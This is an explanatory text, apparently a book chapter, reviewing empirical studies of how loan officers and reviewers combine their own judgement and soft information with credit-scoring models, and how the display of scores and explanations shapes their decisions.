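*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) gives more direct evidence about how people process information, using data from a large Chinese lender to small businesses. Liu had all the hard information that the loan officers saw, including applicants' accounts and personal details. The officers could also telephone applicants before deciding how much to lend. The lender assigned applicants to officers at random, so differences between officers' decisions did not come from differences in the applicants they received.

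Liu trained a machine-learning model to predict repayment from the hard information, then used it to design a lending rule that gave larger loans to borrowers who were more likely to repay. Using loans held out of the training data, he estimated that the rule would have increased profit by at least 38%, even though the model had no access to the telephone calls. No lender used the rule, so the figure depends on his estimate of how changing a loan's size would have affected its profit.

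To separate the officers' use of hard and soft information, Liu trained another model for each officer to predict what the officer would lend given only the hard information. If the model predicts a loan of 100,000 yuan, for example, but the officer lends 120,000, Liu attributes the extra 20,000 to soft information, such as a convincing explanation over the telephone.

The extra amount could also reflect the officer's mood or a simple mistake. Liu therefore checked whether these differences predicted how the loans turned out, and found that they strongly did. The officers must have learned something useful that was not in the accounts, although some of the differences may still be noise. Their use of soft information was valuable, but they lost more than they gained from it by handling hard information badly.

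One problem was that the officers considered too few facts. Liu found 147 variables that strongly predicted repayment, while individual officers used only 25 to 56. They also tended to add up the effects of separate facts, whereas the repayment model could pick up combinations, such as a level of debt that is dangerous only for a firm with irregular sales.

The officers also overreacted to striking figures. Among borrowers who defaulted, 28.1% had a very bad number in their accounts, compared with 15.8% of those who repaid. Such a number was therefore 1.78 times as common among defaulters (28.1/15.8). It would raise a 15% chance of default to about 24%, so roughly three out of four such borrowers would still repay. The officers lent them too little, judged against the repayment model.

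The same striking figures were also useful, because they led officers to gather more soft information. Liu explains this as a sensible use of limited time. If an applicant's cash flow suddenly jumps, a telephone call can establish whether the business is growing or received a single unusual payment. A call about an ordinary month is less likely to change the decision. The officers therefore noticed which applications needed a question, even though they misjudged how much a bad number should count.

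To keep some of the officers' knowledge in an automated rule, Liu also trained a model on loans made by the officers who were best at gathering soft information. The model gave more weight to recorded facts that tended to accompany what those officers had learned, and it made better decisions than either the officers or the original model. This method captures only the soft information that is reflected in the records, so learning an unusual fact about one firm would still require a call.

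### Human reviewers at LendingClub

Evidence from LendingClub, an American platform on which investors fund loans to individuals, points in the other direction. An algorithm sets each borrower's interest rate, and staff then verify some applications and can change the rate. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined what these reviewers added.

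Lenders usually send their most doubtful applications for human review, which makes it hard to tell whether the reviewers found a problem or received worse borrowers. LendingClub also picked some borrowers for verification at random. Using the platform's data from 2007 to 2020, Woo and colleagues grouped borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles and compared those who had been through human review with those who had not.

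Human review led to significantly higher interest rates for borrowers with the same profile. Woo and colleagues found that the reviewers' adjustments predicted default, even after accounting for the algorithm's own estimate. This suggests that the reviewers could judge risk, because adding the same amount to every loan as a precaution would not have helped to predict who defaulted.

This pattern could also arise because a reviewer's rate increase raises the monthly payments, which could itself push a borrower into default. To test this, Woo and colleagues used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding as an instrumental variable, an outside event that changes interest rates without otherwise affecting whether borrowers repay. If higher rates were causing the defaults, borrowers whose rates rose because of the shock should also have defaulted more often. The researchers concluded that the adjustments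 mostly reflected existing risk that the algorithm had missed.

The test works only if the funding shock affected defaults solely through interest rates. If it also changed who applied for loans or how strictly staff reviewed applications, the test could not separate the two explanations. The main comparison has a similar weak point. LendingClub verified some borrowers because their applications required it, and if any of them remained among the supposedly random cases, they may have been riskier in ways that the matched profiles did not show.

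In Woo and colleagues' model of the reviewers' behaviour, undercharging a risky borrower is worse for the reviewer than overcharging a safe one. Reviewers therefore add something for the risk that the algorithm missed and something more out of caution, which could come from concern about blame, uncertainty about the algorithm or algorithm aversion. Some sound borrowers may have paid too much or gone elsewhere, so better prediction of default does not establish that LendingClub or its investors made more money.

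### New information and the reviewer's pay

People had different jobs in the two American studies. The car lender's underwriters made the whole decision without the system, while LendingClub's reviewers started from the algorithm's rate and adjusted it. A reviewer who adjusts the rate only slightly keeps the model's consistent handling of hard information, so a modest amount of good judgement can more easily improve the result.

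It is less clear whether the reviewers knew anything the algorithm did not. Woo and colleagues believe the reviewers mainly interpreted the same borrower information differently. If so, the reviewers' success is a real exception to Grove and Meehl's warning against reweighting facts that a formula already includes. But checking an application can also produce new facts. Two borrowers might each report an income of $60,000 and have identical profiles in the data, but a reviewer who asks for payslips could find that only one of them earns that much. Charging the other borrower a higher rate would then be closer to a broken-leg override. Officers who interview applicants after seeing a model's recommendation can also learn new facts.

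Pay and blame could explain why people erred in opposite directions. The car underwriters earned a commission for winning a loan, and they charged too little. The LendingClub reviewers, if Woo and colleagues are right about their motives, had more to fear from a default than from an excessive rate, and they charged more. Neither arrangement rewarded accuracy alone. Neither study varied people's pay while keeping their information the same, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference came from pay and how much from information.

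Evidence from the pandemic suggests that new information can matter a great deal even in car lending. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2026) studied car loans during COVID-19, when the economy no longer resembled the years on which lenders had built their models. Default rates on automatically approved loans worsened substantially relative to those on loans approved by people, especially among higher-risk borrowers, the group for which the automated system had its largest lead in the earlier experiment.

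The lenders in Khoei's data did not assign applications at random, so her comparison is weaker than the experiment. The automated systems' decline relative to human underwriters also does not mean that they became worse than people overall. But the experiment's data ended before the pandemic, so it cannot show how the equation would have performed once millions of borrowers' jobs were at risk. An underwriter could know that a restaurant had closed that week, while a model fitted to earlier years would still count its waiter's payslips as evidence of a steady income.

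## What loan officers add to a model in small-business credit

At a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, loan officers assessed every applicant from 2016 to 2020, and a machine-learning model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have made the final decision with the model's recommendation in front of them. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, used the company's records to estimate how much profit the officers add to what the model would have earned alone.

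### Why the company returned to loan officers

The company's main clients are business owners who want to borrow several hundred thousand yuan. It hired officers again for two reasons. First, a new rule capped its interest rates at 24%. The model had handled risky applicants by charging them more, and the cap limited how far it could do this. If a default costs 60 per 100 lent, as in the earlier example, a lender that can earn at most 24 breaks even at a default probability of 24/84, or about 29%, and no permitted rate makes a riskier loan worthwhile. Second, competition pushed the company to lend to a broader range of businesses, and it expected soft information to matter more for these clients.

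Neither reason implies that the model had become worse at predicting default. The officers were also new to the company, which recruited experienced people from other lenders instead of bringing back those it had employed before 2021.

An application now starts with a customer officer, who works in sales, helps the applicant fill in the form and collects the firm's accounts. The model combines these with more than 20,000 variables from other sources, including the central bank's credit registry and records of the applicant's spending. Its report recommends approval or rejection and suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term, even when it recommends rejection.

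The company assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes. The officer then accepts or rejects the application, sets the terms and writes down the reasons, including anything new from the meeting. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had risen because of work on the family home, and that the work was now finished. The model had data on the higher debt, but probably not on the reason for it.

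### Estimating an officer's contribution

The officers often departed from the model, and by wide margins. The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024, and the model had recommended rejecting 61% of them. On average, the officers set a credit limit of about 162,000 yuan instead of the model's 127,000, charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and allowed 25 months for repayment instead of 17.

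Chen and colleagues judge these decisions by comparing the actual profit on each loan with an imputed profit, an estimate of what the company would have earned on the model's terms. In one example, the model recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 and repaid it within a year, which earned the company 5,933 yuan after discounting the later payments. Chen and colleagues assume that with half the limit, the borrower would have drawn half as much. A loan of 50,000 yuan at the model's rate would have earned 3,491 yuan, so the officer added 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount lent.

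By this measure, the officers added value on average. Profit per loan was 13,153 yuan, compared with an imputed 12,109. As a share of the amount lent, which weights small and large loans equally, their average contribution was only 0.21%. It varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, and the officers reduced profit on 43% of the loans.

The average depends heavily on the assumption about how much people borrow. If the borrower in the example had needed 100,000 yuan and drawn all of it under either limit, the model's terms would have earned 6,982 yuan, and the officer's lower interest rate would have cost the company 1.05% of the amount lent. Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that borrowers with higher limits draw more, about 0.9 yuan for each extra yuan of limit. But officers may have given higher limits to applicants who said they needed more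 money, which would produce the same pattern.

The calculation can be written as

contribution = officer's profit rate − (model's limit / officer's limit) × model's profit rate.

In the example this is 5.93 − ½ × 6.98, or 2.44. If the officer had set half the model's limit and the two profit rates had stayed the same, the result would have been 5.93 − 2 × 6.98, or about −8. The measure therefore favours officers who lend more than the model suggests and heavily penalises those who lend less. Differences in loan size account for more than a third of the variation in the officers' contributions, and differences in interest rates for about 4%.

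Caution may be worth more than this suggests, because the calculation assumes that the borrower would have repaid equally well on either set of terms. That assumption is hardest to accept for applicants the model would have rejected. In those cases, Chen and colleagues suppose that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average interest rate, but they still use the actual borrower's repayment record. If an officer overrules a rejection and the borrower defaults, the calculation counts part of the default against the model, even though the model would have rejected the loan.

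About 16% of the loans defaulted, which the company defines as a payment more than ten days late. The company usually recovers at least the principal, partly because China has no personal bankruptcy and partly because its collectors may put pressure on a borrower's relatives and business contacts. Recovering the principal limits the error, but it also means the results may not apply to lenders who lose most of their money on a default.

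The records leave out rejected applications because Chinese privacy law does not allow the company to keep them. Nobody can count the model's rejections that officers upheld, so the 61% is not the rate at which officers overruled its rejections. Chen and colleagues argue that the missing applications do not affect their results. According to the company, officers rarely refuse an applicant the model has accepted, so in almost all the missing cases the officer and the model agreed. If officers did sometimes refuse such an applicant, for instance because the interview exposed forged accounts, the study would miss some of their most valuable overrides.

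### Soft information, sales targets and fatigue

Chen and colleagues then examined when officers contributed more or less. They measured soft information using the officers' written reasons. Three assistants labelled the topics in 2,000 of these comments, and the researchers trained a language model on the labels to classify the rest. The table shows how much an officer's contribution differed when a loan had a given feature, in percentage points of the amount lent. A dagger marks estimates that could easily be due to chance.

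| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote long comments | 25% | +0.37 | +0.26† | +0.48 |
| Comments discuss the firm's prospects | 14% | +0.22 | +0.02† | +0.47 |
| Comments mention family support | 13% | +0.46 | +0.20† | +0.79 |
| Comments explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15† |
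| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31† |
| Customer officer works in a remote province | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20† |
| Officer was behind on approvals | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents the model already had | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 26% | −0.23 | 0.00† | −0.60 |
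| Officer approved the loan around a holiday | 5% | −0.39 | −0.22† | −0.85 |

The first five rows suggest that soft information helps, but officers may write longer comments when they raise the limit, since doubling the model's limit takes more justification than accepting it. Higher limits also raise the calculated contribution, so long comments could accompany high contributions even if the officer had learned nothing useful.

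As a check, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming that borrowers would have drawn the same amount under the model's limit, or the full limit if it was lower than that amount. This removes most of the reward for lending more. Of the five soft-information estimates, only those for explanations of lawsuits or odd cash flow and, more weakly, for referrals still held up. The explanations are the closest of the five to Meehl's broken leg, because the officer learns why a figure available to the model does not mean what it usually means.

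The estimates for shared origins, remote areas and sales pressure all held up under the same check, though they became smaller. The contribution was one percentage point lower on loans where the officer came from the borrower's home province, even though such an officer might have had useful local knowledge. Chen and colleagues attribute this to favouritism. Most Chinese provinces have tens of millions of inhabitants, so a shared province is a loose measure of a personal tie, and the effect of real friendships could be larger. In remote provinces the likely problem is weak supervision. Loan officers are supposed to visit customer officers to check that they do not misrepresent applicants, and distance makes those visits harder.

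Sales pressure affected many more loans. The company shows each officer's approvals on a large screen in the meeting room, updated throughout the day. Chen and colleagues counted an officer as behind if their approvals so far that day were below the median for all officers over the same hours in the previous week. Officers who were behind contributed 0.7 points less. The car underwriters in the American experiment also lent on worse terms when their pay depended on winning loans.

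The evidence on algorithm aversion is less direct. Chen and colleagues reason that the model has its greatest advantage with borrowers who owe money to several lenders, so officers ought to defer to it more on those loans. The officers' screen tags these borrowers. Poor results on these loans could mean that officers distrust the model or that the applications are hard to judge. A request for bank statements the model has already processed may also show distrust, or it may be a sensible check on the inputs. In an analysis of all twelve features together, the estimate for such requests was no longer distinguishable from zero.

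The researchers use peak hours (10 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 5 p.m.) and working days next to public holidays as signs of mental fatigue. A tired officer might make worse changes to the model's terms or might simply accept them, which would be closer to automation bias. Either behaviour could produce the 0.23-point drop at peak hours, which would bring an officer's average contribution down to roughly zero.

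The twelve features, together with the month, the borrower's industry and the officer's identity, explain only about 3% of the variation in contributions. A manager could use them to improve working conditions, but not to predict which overrides will make money.

### The new evaluation policy of July 2024

In the first half of 2024 the company had no formal policy for evaluating its loan officers. They received a salary and a bonus, and the loan department's main target was the number of approvals. From 1 July the company evaluated officers by giving equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans over the previous twelve months.

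Some of the changes were what the company would have wanted. Comments about a firm's prospects or family support were associated with little or no extra profit before July and with clearly higher profit afterwards. Losses on loans to people from the officer's own province fell from 1.57 points to 0.31, and losses on loans in remote provinces fell from 0.88 to 0.20. An officer who would be held responsible for a default had more reason to question a friend's application or a distant colleague's description of a client.

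But officers who were behind on approvals did worse than before, perhaps because the policy still rewarded volume. Their contribution also fell further on borrowers with several loans and at peak hours. Chen and colleagues conclude that officers relied less on the model once their pay depended on loan quality, and that the extra care tired them. One officer told the researchers that more than ten years' experience had given the officers better judgement than the model.

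It is uncertain how much of this the policy caused. The policy applied to every officer at once, so there is no comparison group. At about the same time, the company separated the loan department from the department that finds new clients, which could by itself have reduced favouritism and pressure to approve loans. The study also leaves out loans that borrowers had not finished repaying when the researchers collected the data, which probably removed more loans from the second half of the year than from the first.

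### Trade creditors who could adjust the model's credit line

An experiment in the United States avoids the main weakness of the Zhejiang study because it has a control group. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B, a company that scores business customers for their suppliers. A supplier that delivers goods before being paid is lending to its customer, and economists call it a trade creditor. These loans usually carry no interest, so the supplier's main decision is how much credit to allow.

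Credit2B's neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time, and the company converts the prediction into a score and a recommended credit line. Many suppliers have to attach this recommendation to their internal approval documents. Before the experiment, they could depart from it, except that some needed a senior manager's permission and others had to follow it strictly.

On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers a slider on each customer's page. The slider started at the recommended credit line, and the supplier could move it towards "conservative" or "aggressive". The adjusted figure then appeared in the credit report, which satisfied the documentation rules. The instructions told suppliers to move the slider if they had private information about the customer, which is close to the reason Grove and Meehl would accept for overriding a recommendation.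 The other suppliers continued to see a fixed number, so the experiment compares more discretion with less.

The treated suppliers used their new freedom, and the average gap between actual credit and the recommended line rose by about 18 percentage points more in their group than in the control group. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores, but did not lend more in total.

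Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more among the treated suppliers than in the control group, even though lending to lower-scored customers would normally increase it. The treated suppliers' customers were also less likely to end up with a collection agency, and their Experian scores improved by 2 to 3 points more on a 100-point scale. Experian is a separate credit bureau that did not use the suppliers' lending data from Credit2B.

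The benefit came almost entirely from private companies with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. For listed companies, and for private ones that used social media, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it. Suppliers may know things about an obscure customer that are not public. One comment in Credit2B's files records a customer's promise to pay eventually because the supplier had been generous with its terms from the start. Suppliers had commented more often on the customers whose credit they changed most.

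Discretion made credit risk worse where a customer had many suppliers to choose from. Late payment rose on those accounts, and Experian scores fell by 1.2 points relative to the control group. The treated suppliers may have accepted the added risk to win business, since their orders grew 68% more than the control group's. That figure is very large for a short period, and it relies partly on customers' own projections. If it is roughly right, some overrides that look like errors in a study of default were reasonable commercial decisions, because the model predicts late payment and doesn't account for sales.

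Random assignment makes it fairly safe to attribute the average improvement to the slider. The results for particular groups of customers are less certain, because Costello and colleagues did not register in advance which groups they would compare. In a separate machine-learning search, the amount of credit received changed most for private companies with little or no social media, but the researchers did not test whether those companies paid better. The study covers only two months of payments, which is too short to capture most business failures. Credit2B did not save the slider's movements, so the researchers inferred its use from the amounts lent. Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

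### How much soft information can become data

The social-media result suggests that soft information can become hard information. When a firm posts about new products or a recall, a model can use facts that once reached only people who dealt with the firm. Costello and colleagues conclude that scoring models now use such sources, although firms with an online presence may also be easier to score for other reasons. The Zhejiang lender could also feed its officers' comments into its model, since the researchers have shown that software can sort the comments by topic.

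Banks have long turned some soft information into data by asking staff to grade it. At a large American commercial bank, staff give letter grades on questions such as how well a borrower's managers responded to a downturn. A scorecard rates the borrower's risk from 1 to 15, and a bank manager then reviews the file and can change the rating. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers Versus Machines*, tested whether an algorithm could predict the final rating, using 37,449 ratings of 4,414 customers from 2010 to 2018.

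Their best algorithm, a random forest that combines the votes of 500 decision trees, matched the manager's final rating in just under 96% of cases. Managers changed more than a third of the ratings in the most common category, so the algorithm could not have done this by repeating the scorecard. Yet the letter grades, together with other categories such as industry, added only 0.6 percentage points to its accuracy. The scorecard and the borrowers' financial figures, in some combination, apparently already contained most of what the managers expressed through their adjustments.

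The 96% may overstate how well the algorithm would assess an unfamiliar firm. The bank rated each customer more than eight times on average, and some more than 50 times. If a customer's ratings were divided between the training and test data, the forest could match the firm by its figures and repeat the manager's earlier judgement. It would then depend on a manager having assessed the firm at least once.

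Harding and Vasconcelos also did not test whether the managers' ratings were right, partly because the data contained only 359 defaults. An algorithm that copies the managers' ratings also copies their mistakes. The study shows that the managers' judgement was largely predictable. That makes the judgement cheaper to reproduce but is little evidence of its value. The few unpredictable ratings could be careless errors, or cases where a manager knew something the form had no field for.

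Banks that adopt AI scoring might treat their long-standing clients differently. Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi (2025) examined this at 124 Italian banks in 2019 and 2020 in *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements. They used a Bank of Italy survey to identify the banks that assessed borrowers with AI, of which there were 9 at the start and 14 at the end. They measured a bank's soft information about a firm by the length of their relationship. To allow for differences between firms, they compared loans to the same firm from different banks in the same quarter.

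In 2019, firms with longer relationships with their bank paid higher interest on term loans, and their credit grew more slowly, if the bank did not use AI scoring. A bank that knows a firm well can charge it more because rival banks cannot easily tell whether the firm is sound. This effect was weaker at banks with AI scoring, so their long-standing clients got better terms.

The pattern reversed during the pandemic at the banks without AI scoring, which became more generous in 2020 to firms they had known for longer. The effect of a long relationship shifted by 1.36% for loan volume and by 0.09 percentage points for interest rates. Banks with AI scoring hardly changed how they treated such firms. As a result, the two kinds of bank offered similar terms during the crisis, and long-standing clients of AI banks lost the advantage they had in 2019.

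The difference had a modest effect on the firms. During the pandemic, a firm at the upper quartile of relationship length had about 5% more in term loans than one at the lower quartile. The gap was only about 2% where a bank with AI scoring was the main lender and supplied half of the firm's credit. Firms with longer relationships also invested more and spent more on staff, and AI scoring reduced these effects slightly.

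Gambacorta and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI banks respond more to a firm's own condition than to the state of the economy. The study does not report which loans defaulted, so it cannot show whether the extra lending in 2020 rescued sound firms or kept weak ones alive. The AI banks were also few and tended to be larger than the others, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the technology from other differences in how these banks operate.

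Relationship length may also reflect an unwritten promise of support, in addition to information about the firm. Gambacorta and colleagues acknowledge that a firm paying more in good years may be buying such a promise for bad ones. A bank could record everything its officers know about the firm and still lend it less in a crisis if it chose not to keep the promise.

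## How the display of a score changes lending decisions

Credit2B gave suppliers a slider that changed what they could do with the model's recommendation without changing the model. A lender can also change only the display, which might show a probability, a label, a list of reasons, or nothing until the officer has reached a view. Experiments with professional lenders have found that these choices affect how accurate people are, how hard they work and which recommendations they override.

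### A probability or a pass mark

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested whether lenders would decide better with less detail. They recruited about 150 American loan officers, underwriters and loan processors with an average of 12 years' experience. The participants read shortened versions of real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender, and approved or denied each one.

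Each application listed the loan size, the regular payment, the applicant's age, income and time in the current job, and credit scores from three outside sources. A model trained on Home Credit's records estimated the chance that the applicant would repay on time, so a high score from the model means low risk, the reverse of a default probability.

Each specialist made ten decisions with each of five displays, in random order. One display had no score, one had the model's probability of repayment, and the other three showed only whether that probability was above a pass mark of 30%, 50% or 70%. Specialists earned 10 cents each time they approved someone who repaid or denied someone who did not. Because either kind of error lost them the same 10 cents, the best rule was to approve whenever the chance of repayment was above 50%.

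| Display or rule | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No score | 67.8% |
| Probability | 69.8% |
| Pass mark of 30% | 68.8% |
| Pass mark of 50% | 73.8% |
| Pass mark of 70% | 66.6% |
| Approving everyone | 66% |
| Following the model alone | 82% |

With the 50% pass mark, specialists were right 6 percentage points more often than with no score and 4 points more often than with the full probability. They also took about three seconds less per application than with the probability. The 2-point gain from showing the probability instead of no score could be due to chance. According to Dreyfuss and Hoong's introduction, the pass mark closed 40% of the gap between specialists' accuracy with the probability and the model's own accuracy, but the figures in the table imply about a third.

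The model used every fact in the application, and once its estimate was known, the specialists' own estimates did not help to predict repayment. Because the model's scores were sound, the specialists would have done best by following them every time. Automation bias could not hurt them here, since their only possible mistake was to rely on the scores too little.

### Why less detail can help

The pass mark contains less information than the probability, because anyone who sees the probability can work out whether it is above 50%. The mark can improve decisions only if people misuse the probability.

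Suppose a specialist reads 100 applications and thinks each applicant has a 40% chance of repaying. The model gives 50 of them a 60% chance and the other 50 a 90% chance. The specialist combines the two estimates, giving two-thirds of the weight to their own and one-third to the model's. Suppose also that the model's estimates are sound and the specialist's reading adds no information.

| What the specialist sees | Specialist's combined estimate | Decision |
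|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46.7% | Deny |
| 90% | 56.7% | Approve |
| "Above 50%" | 51.7% | Approve |

When the screen shows the probabilities, the specialist denies the first 50 applicants, of whom 20 would have defaulted, and approves the second 50, of whom 45 repay, making 65 correct decisions. When it shows only the pass mark, the specialist cannot tell the two groups apart and treats each applicant as an average case, with a score of 75%. The combined estimate is then just above 50%, so the specialist approves all 100 and makes 75 correct decisions.

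The pass mark has to be set at the right level. A mark of 70% would group applicants scored at 60% with much weaker ones, and the specialist would still deny them. A mark of 30% would pass applicants scored at 40%. If the model scored equal numbers at 40%, 60% and 90%, the average score above that mark would be 63%, the combined estimate would be about 48%, and the specialist would deny everyone, even those scored at 90%. This fits the results, in which showing either of the two badly placed marks worked no better than showing the probability.

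In the experiment, the 50% mark helped mainly by preventing specialists from denying people who would have repaid. The effect was largest when specialists were unsure, with their own estimates between about a third and two-thirds. Specialists with strong views still tended to override the message.

Dreyfuss and Hoong also describe misuse of a score with a formula that economists use for errors in updating beliefs. Written in odds, it is

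odds of repayment = prior odds × evidence in the application × (evidence in the score)^α.

As with the contract in the earlier example, a score that is four times as common among applicants who repay as among those who default should multiply the odds of repayment by four. A specialist with an α of 1 makes this adjustment, while one with an α of ½ only doubles the odds and one with an α of 2 multiplies them by sixteen. An α above 1 represents automation bias, and an α below 1 represents what Dreyfuss and Hoong call automation neglect, which is close to algorithm aversion.

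In theory, a well-placed pass mark can reduce either error, but the best place depends on what the specialist has concluded from the application, which the designer seldom knows. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that, without this knowledge, the pass mark one would use with the score alone is approximately best, provided that small changes to the mark don't greatly change who follows it and that the cases in which people follow it are fairly typical.

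That cut-off was 50% only because both errors cost 10 cents. For the loan in the earlier example, where a default costs far more than a repayment earns, the cut-off would have to be a repayment probability of about 88%. A bank that copied the experiment's 50% cut-off would encourage its officers to make loans that lose money.

A pass mark can also do harm when officers have information that the model lacks. Suppose the 50 applicants scored at 60% have all just lost their main customer, and their true chance of repaying is 40%. A specialist who sees the 60% score denies them and is right about 30, while one who sees only "above 50%" approves them and is right about 20. The display made people follow the model more closely, which improved decisions in the experiment because the model was reliable enough to follow. The same effect would have been dangerous in Allegheny County, where some scores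 were badly wrong.

Dreyfuss and Hoong planned further experiments in which people have private information, such as from an interview. They also mention a contrasting result from Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), who found that in a fact-checking task, grouping an AI system's scores into intervals was no better than showing them in full. Those participants were members of an online panel, not professionals in the field, and each message gave the average score for its interval. Either difference could have affected the result.

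The specialists' choices suggest that letting each officer choose a display would not work well. At the end of the experiment, 69 wanted the probability, 45 a pass mark and 35 no score. Half of those who had done best with a pass mark chose the probability. However, ten decisions per display are too few to identify anyone's best display with confidence, so some of these specialists may have chosen sensibly.

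Some specialists benefited much more than others. Compared with showing no score, the 50% mark raised accuracy by 9.5 points for men and 2.6 points for women. Less experienced specialists made more mistakes without a score and gained more from having one. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that giving each specialist a personal pass mark would add another 2.5 points on average, but they had not yet tested this.

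### Reasons that contradict the recommendation

A lender can also show the reasons for an algorithm's recommendation. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2026) reports a field experiment on microloans that compared four displays. Evaluators had either limited or rich information about each applicant, and either saw the algorithm's reasons or did not. They first made their own decision, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision.

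The final decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone. This is unusual, because people working with an AI system generally do worse than the better of the two. On *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, a web page that summarises his research, Lu reports that disclosing the algorithm's reasons increased the benefit of working together when evaluators had rich information but reduced it when they had little. An evaluator with few facts may have nothing to check a reason against, and so may accept a bad one or reject a good one.

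The most useful reasons were those that seemed to conflict. Wang and his co-authors call this algorithm self-contradiction. Suppose an algorithm adds up points and recommends approval if the total is above zero. For one shopkeeper, it lists three main reasons.

| Reason | Points |
|---|---|
| Steady income | +4 |
| No late payments | +3 |
| Three telephone numbers in a year | −9 |
| Total | −2 |

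The recommendation is to reject, although two of the three reasons favour repayment. An evaluator who notices this can see that the decision depends on the telephone numbers and ask about them. If thieves stole the shopkeeper's telephone twice, the third reason means little, and the total without it is +7. If the shopkeeper was avoiding creditors, the rejection should stand. A contradiction like this shows the evaluator where a new fact could change the decision, but it does not prove an error, because one bad sign can rightly outweigh two good ones.

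In an interview for ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu says that evaluators were much more likely to disagree with recommendations of this kind, and that their disagreements were much more likely to improve the decision. Showing the reasons made overrides more selective without greatly increasing their number. The main benefit was that evaluators rejected fewer sound borrowers without approving significantly more borrowers who defaulted.

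Overriding the algorithm more often did not always improve decisions, because the algorithm was usually right. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases where the algorithm is right in 85, an evaluator who overrides ten recommendations, seven of them wrong, raises the number of correct decisions to 89. Another evaluator who overrides 30 catches 12 of the 15 errors but also reverses 18 correct recommendations, which lowers the number to 79.

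Wang and colleagues also found that evaluators disagreed more when their way of deciding differed from the algorithm's, but the difference did not improve the results. This lack of improvement is what one would expect from Grove and Meehl's warning about reweighting.

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, studied how a large volume of information and machine explanations affected evaluators' decisions at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators with only one of the two did not improve on the machine's decisions. When they had both, the default rate was significantly lower than under the machine alone. Lu and Zhang attribute this to evaluators actively rethinking the case. An explanation drew their attention to a new feature, which they connected with others they had overlooked, and some of these helped them correct the machine's mistake.

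Lu and Zhang report more accurate predictions and smaller gaps between men and women as well as a lower default rate, which alone could mean only that evaluators rejected more people. The two experiments share two authors and study similar loans, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. Still, they suggest that explanations help most when people have a full file to review.

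Explanations can also lead people to override a model on grounds other than accuracy. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as lenders using an AI system's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the system penalised borrowers who were female or not white, participants more often overrode the most profitable recommendation. Participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations were purely financial or Chan hid the borrowers' demographics, which suggests that some participants preferred not to know whether the system penalised borrowers for their sex or race. Loan officers with repayment bonuses may therefore not ask for explanations if their bank provides them only on request.

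### Seeing a score and expecting one

A score can change how people work even before they see it. Paravisini and Schoar demonstrated this in *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (2015) at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes unsecured loans to very small firms. Its borrowers rarely have audited accounts, so loan officers collect the figures themselves. An officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunch and multiplying by the price of a meal.

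A credit committee made up of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists then reviews the file. The committee almost never rejects an application outright, because officers have already screened out weak ones, and it spends most of its effort deciding how much to lend. If the members cannot agree, they send the application to a regional manager or ask the officer to collect more information. Both options are expensive, and a regional manager's base wage is four to eight times a loan officer's.

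In 2010 the bank acquired a scoring model that used only information from the application file, including officers' grades for qualities such as how well organised a business was. The committee therefore already had all the information behind the score. For four months, in eight branches, a research assistant sat with each committee and randomly assigned applications to one of three procedures. The committee decided without a score, saw the score at the start, or made an interim decision knowing that it would see the score immediately after.

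| | No score | Score first | Interim decision, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 335 | 563 | 523 |
| Committee reached a final decision | 89% | 93% | 95% |
| Average time per application | 4.7 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 5.4 minutes |

After adjusting for differences between applications, Paravisini and Schoar estimate that the two procedures with a score raised the share of applications decided by 4.6 percentage points, which cut the undecided share by about 40%. Committees referred fewer applications to regional managers and sent officers back for information less often.

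Committees that saw the score also spent about 46 seconds longer on each application. If they had used the score as a shortcut, they should have been quicker. Most of the extra time went to applications that took long to evaluate, and both the time spent and the number of decisions made rose most for larger loans. Paravisini and Schoar reasonably interpret this as extra effort on difficult cases that committees would otherwise have passed on.

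The interim decisions separate the effect of expecting a score from the effect of seeing one. When committees made these decisions, they had the same information as the control group, except that they knew a score was coming. They still reached a decision 3.9 points more often than the control group, and the difference rose to 5.2 points after they saw the score. By this estimate, three-quarters of the effect arose before committees saw the score, and they almost never changed an interim decision afterwards.

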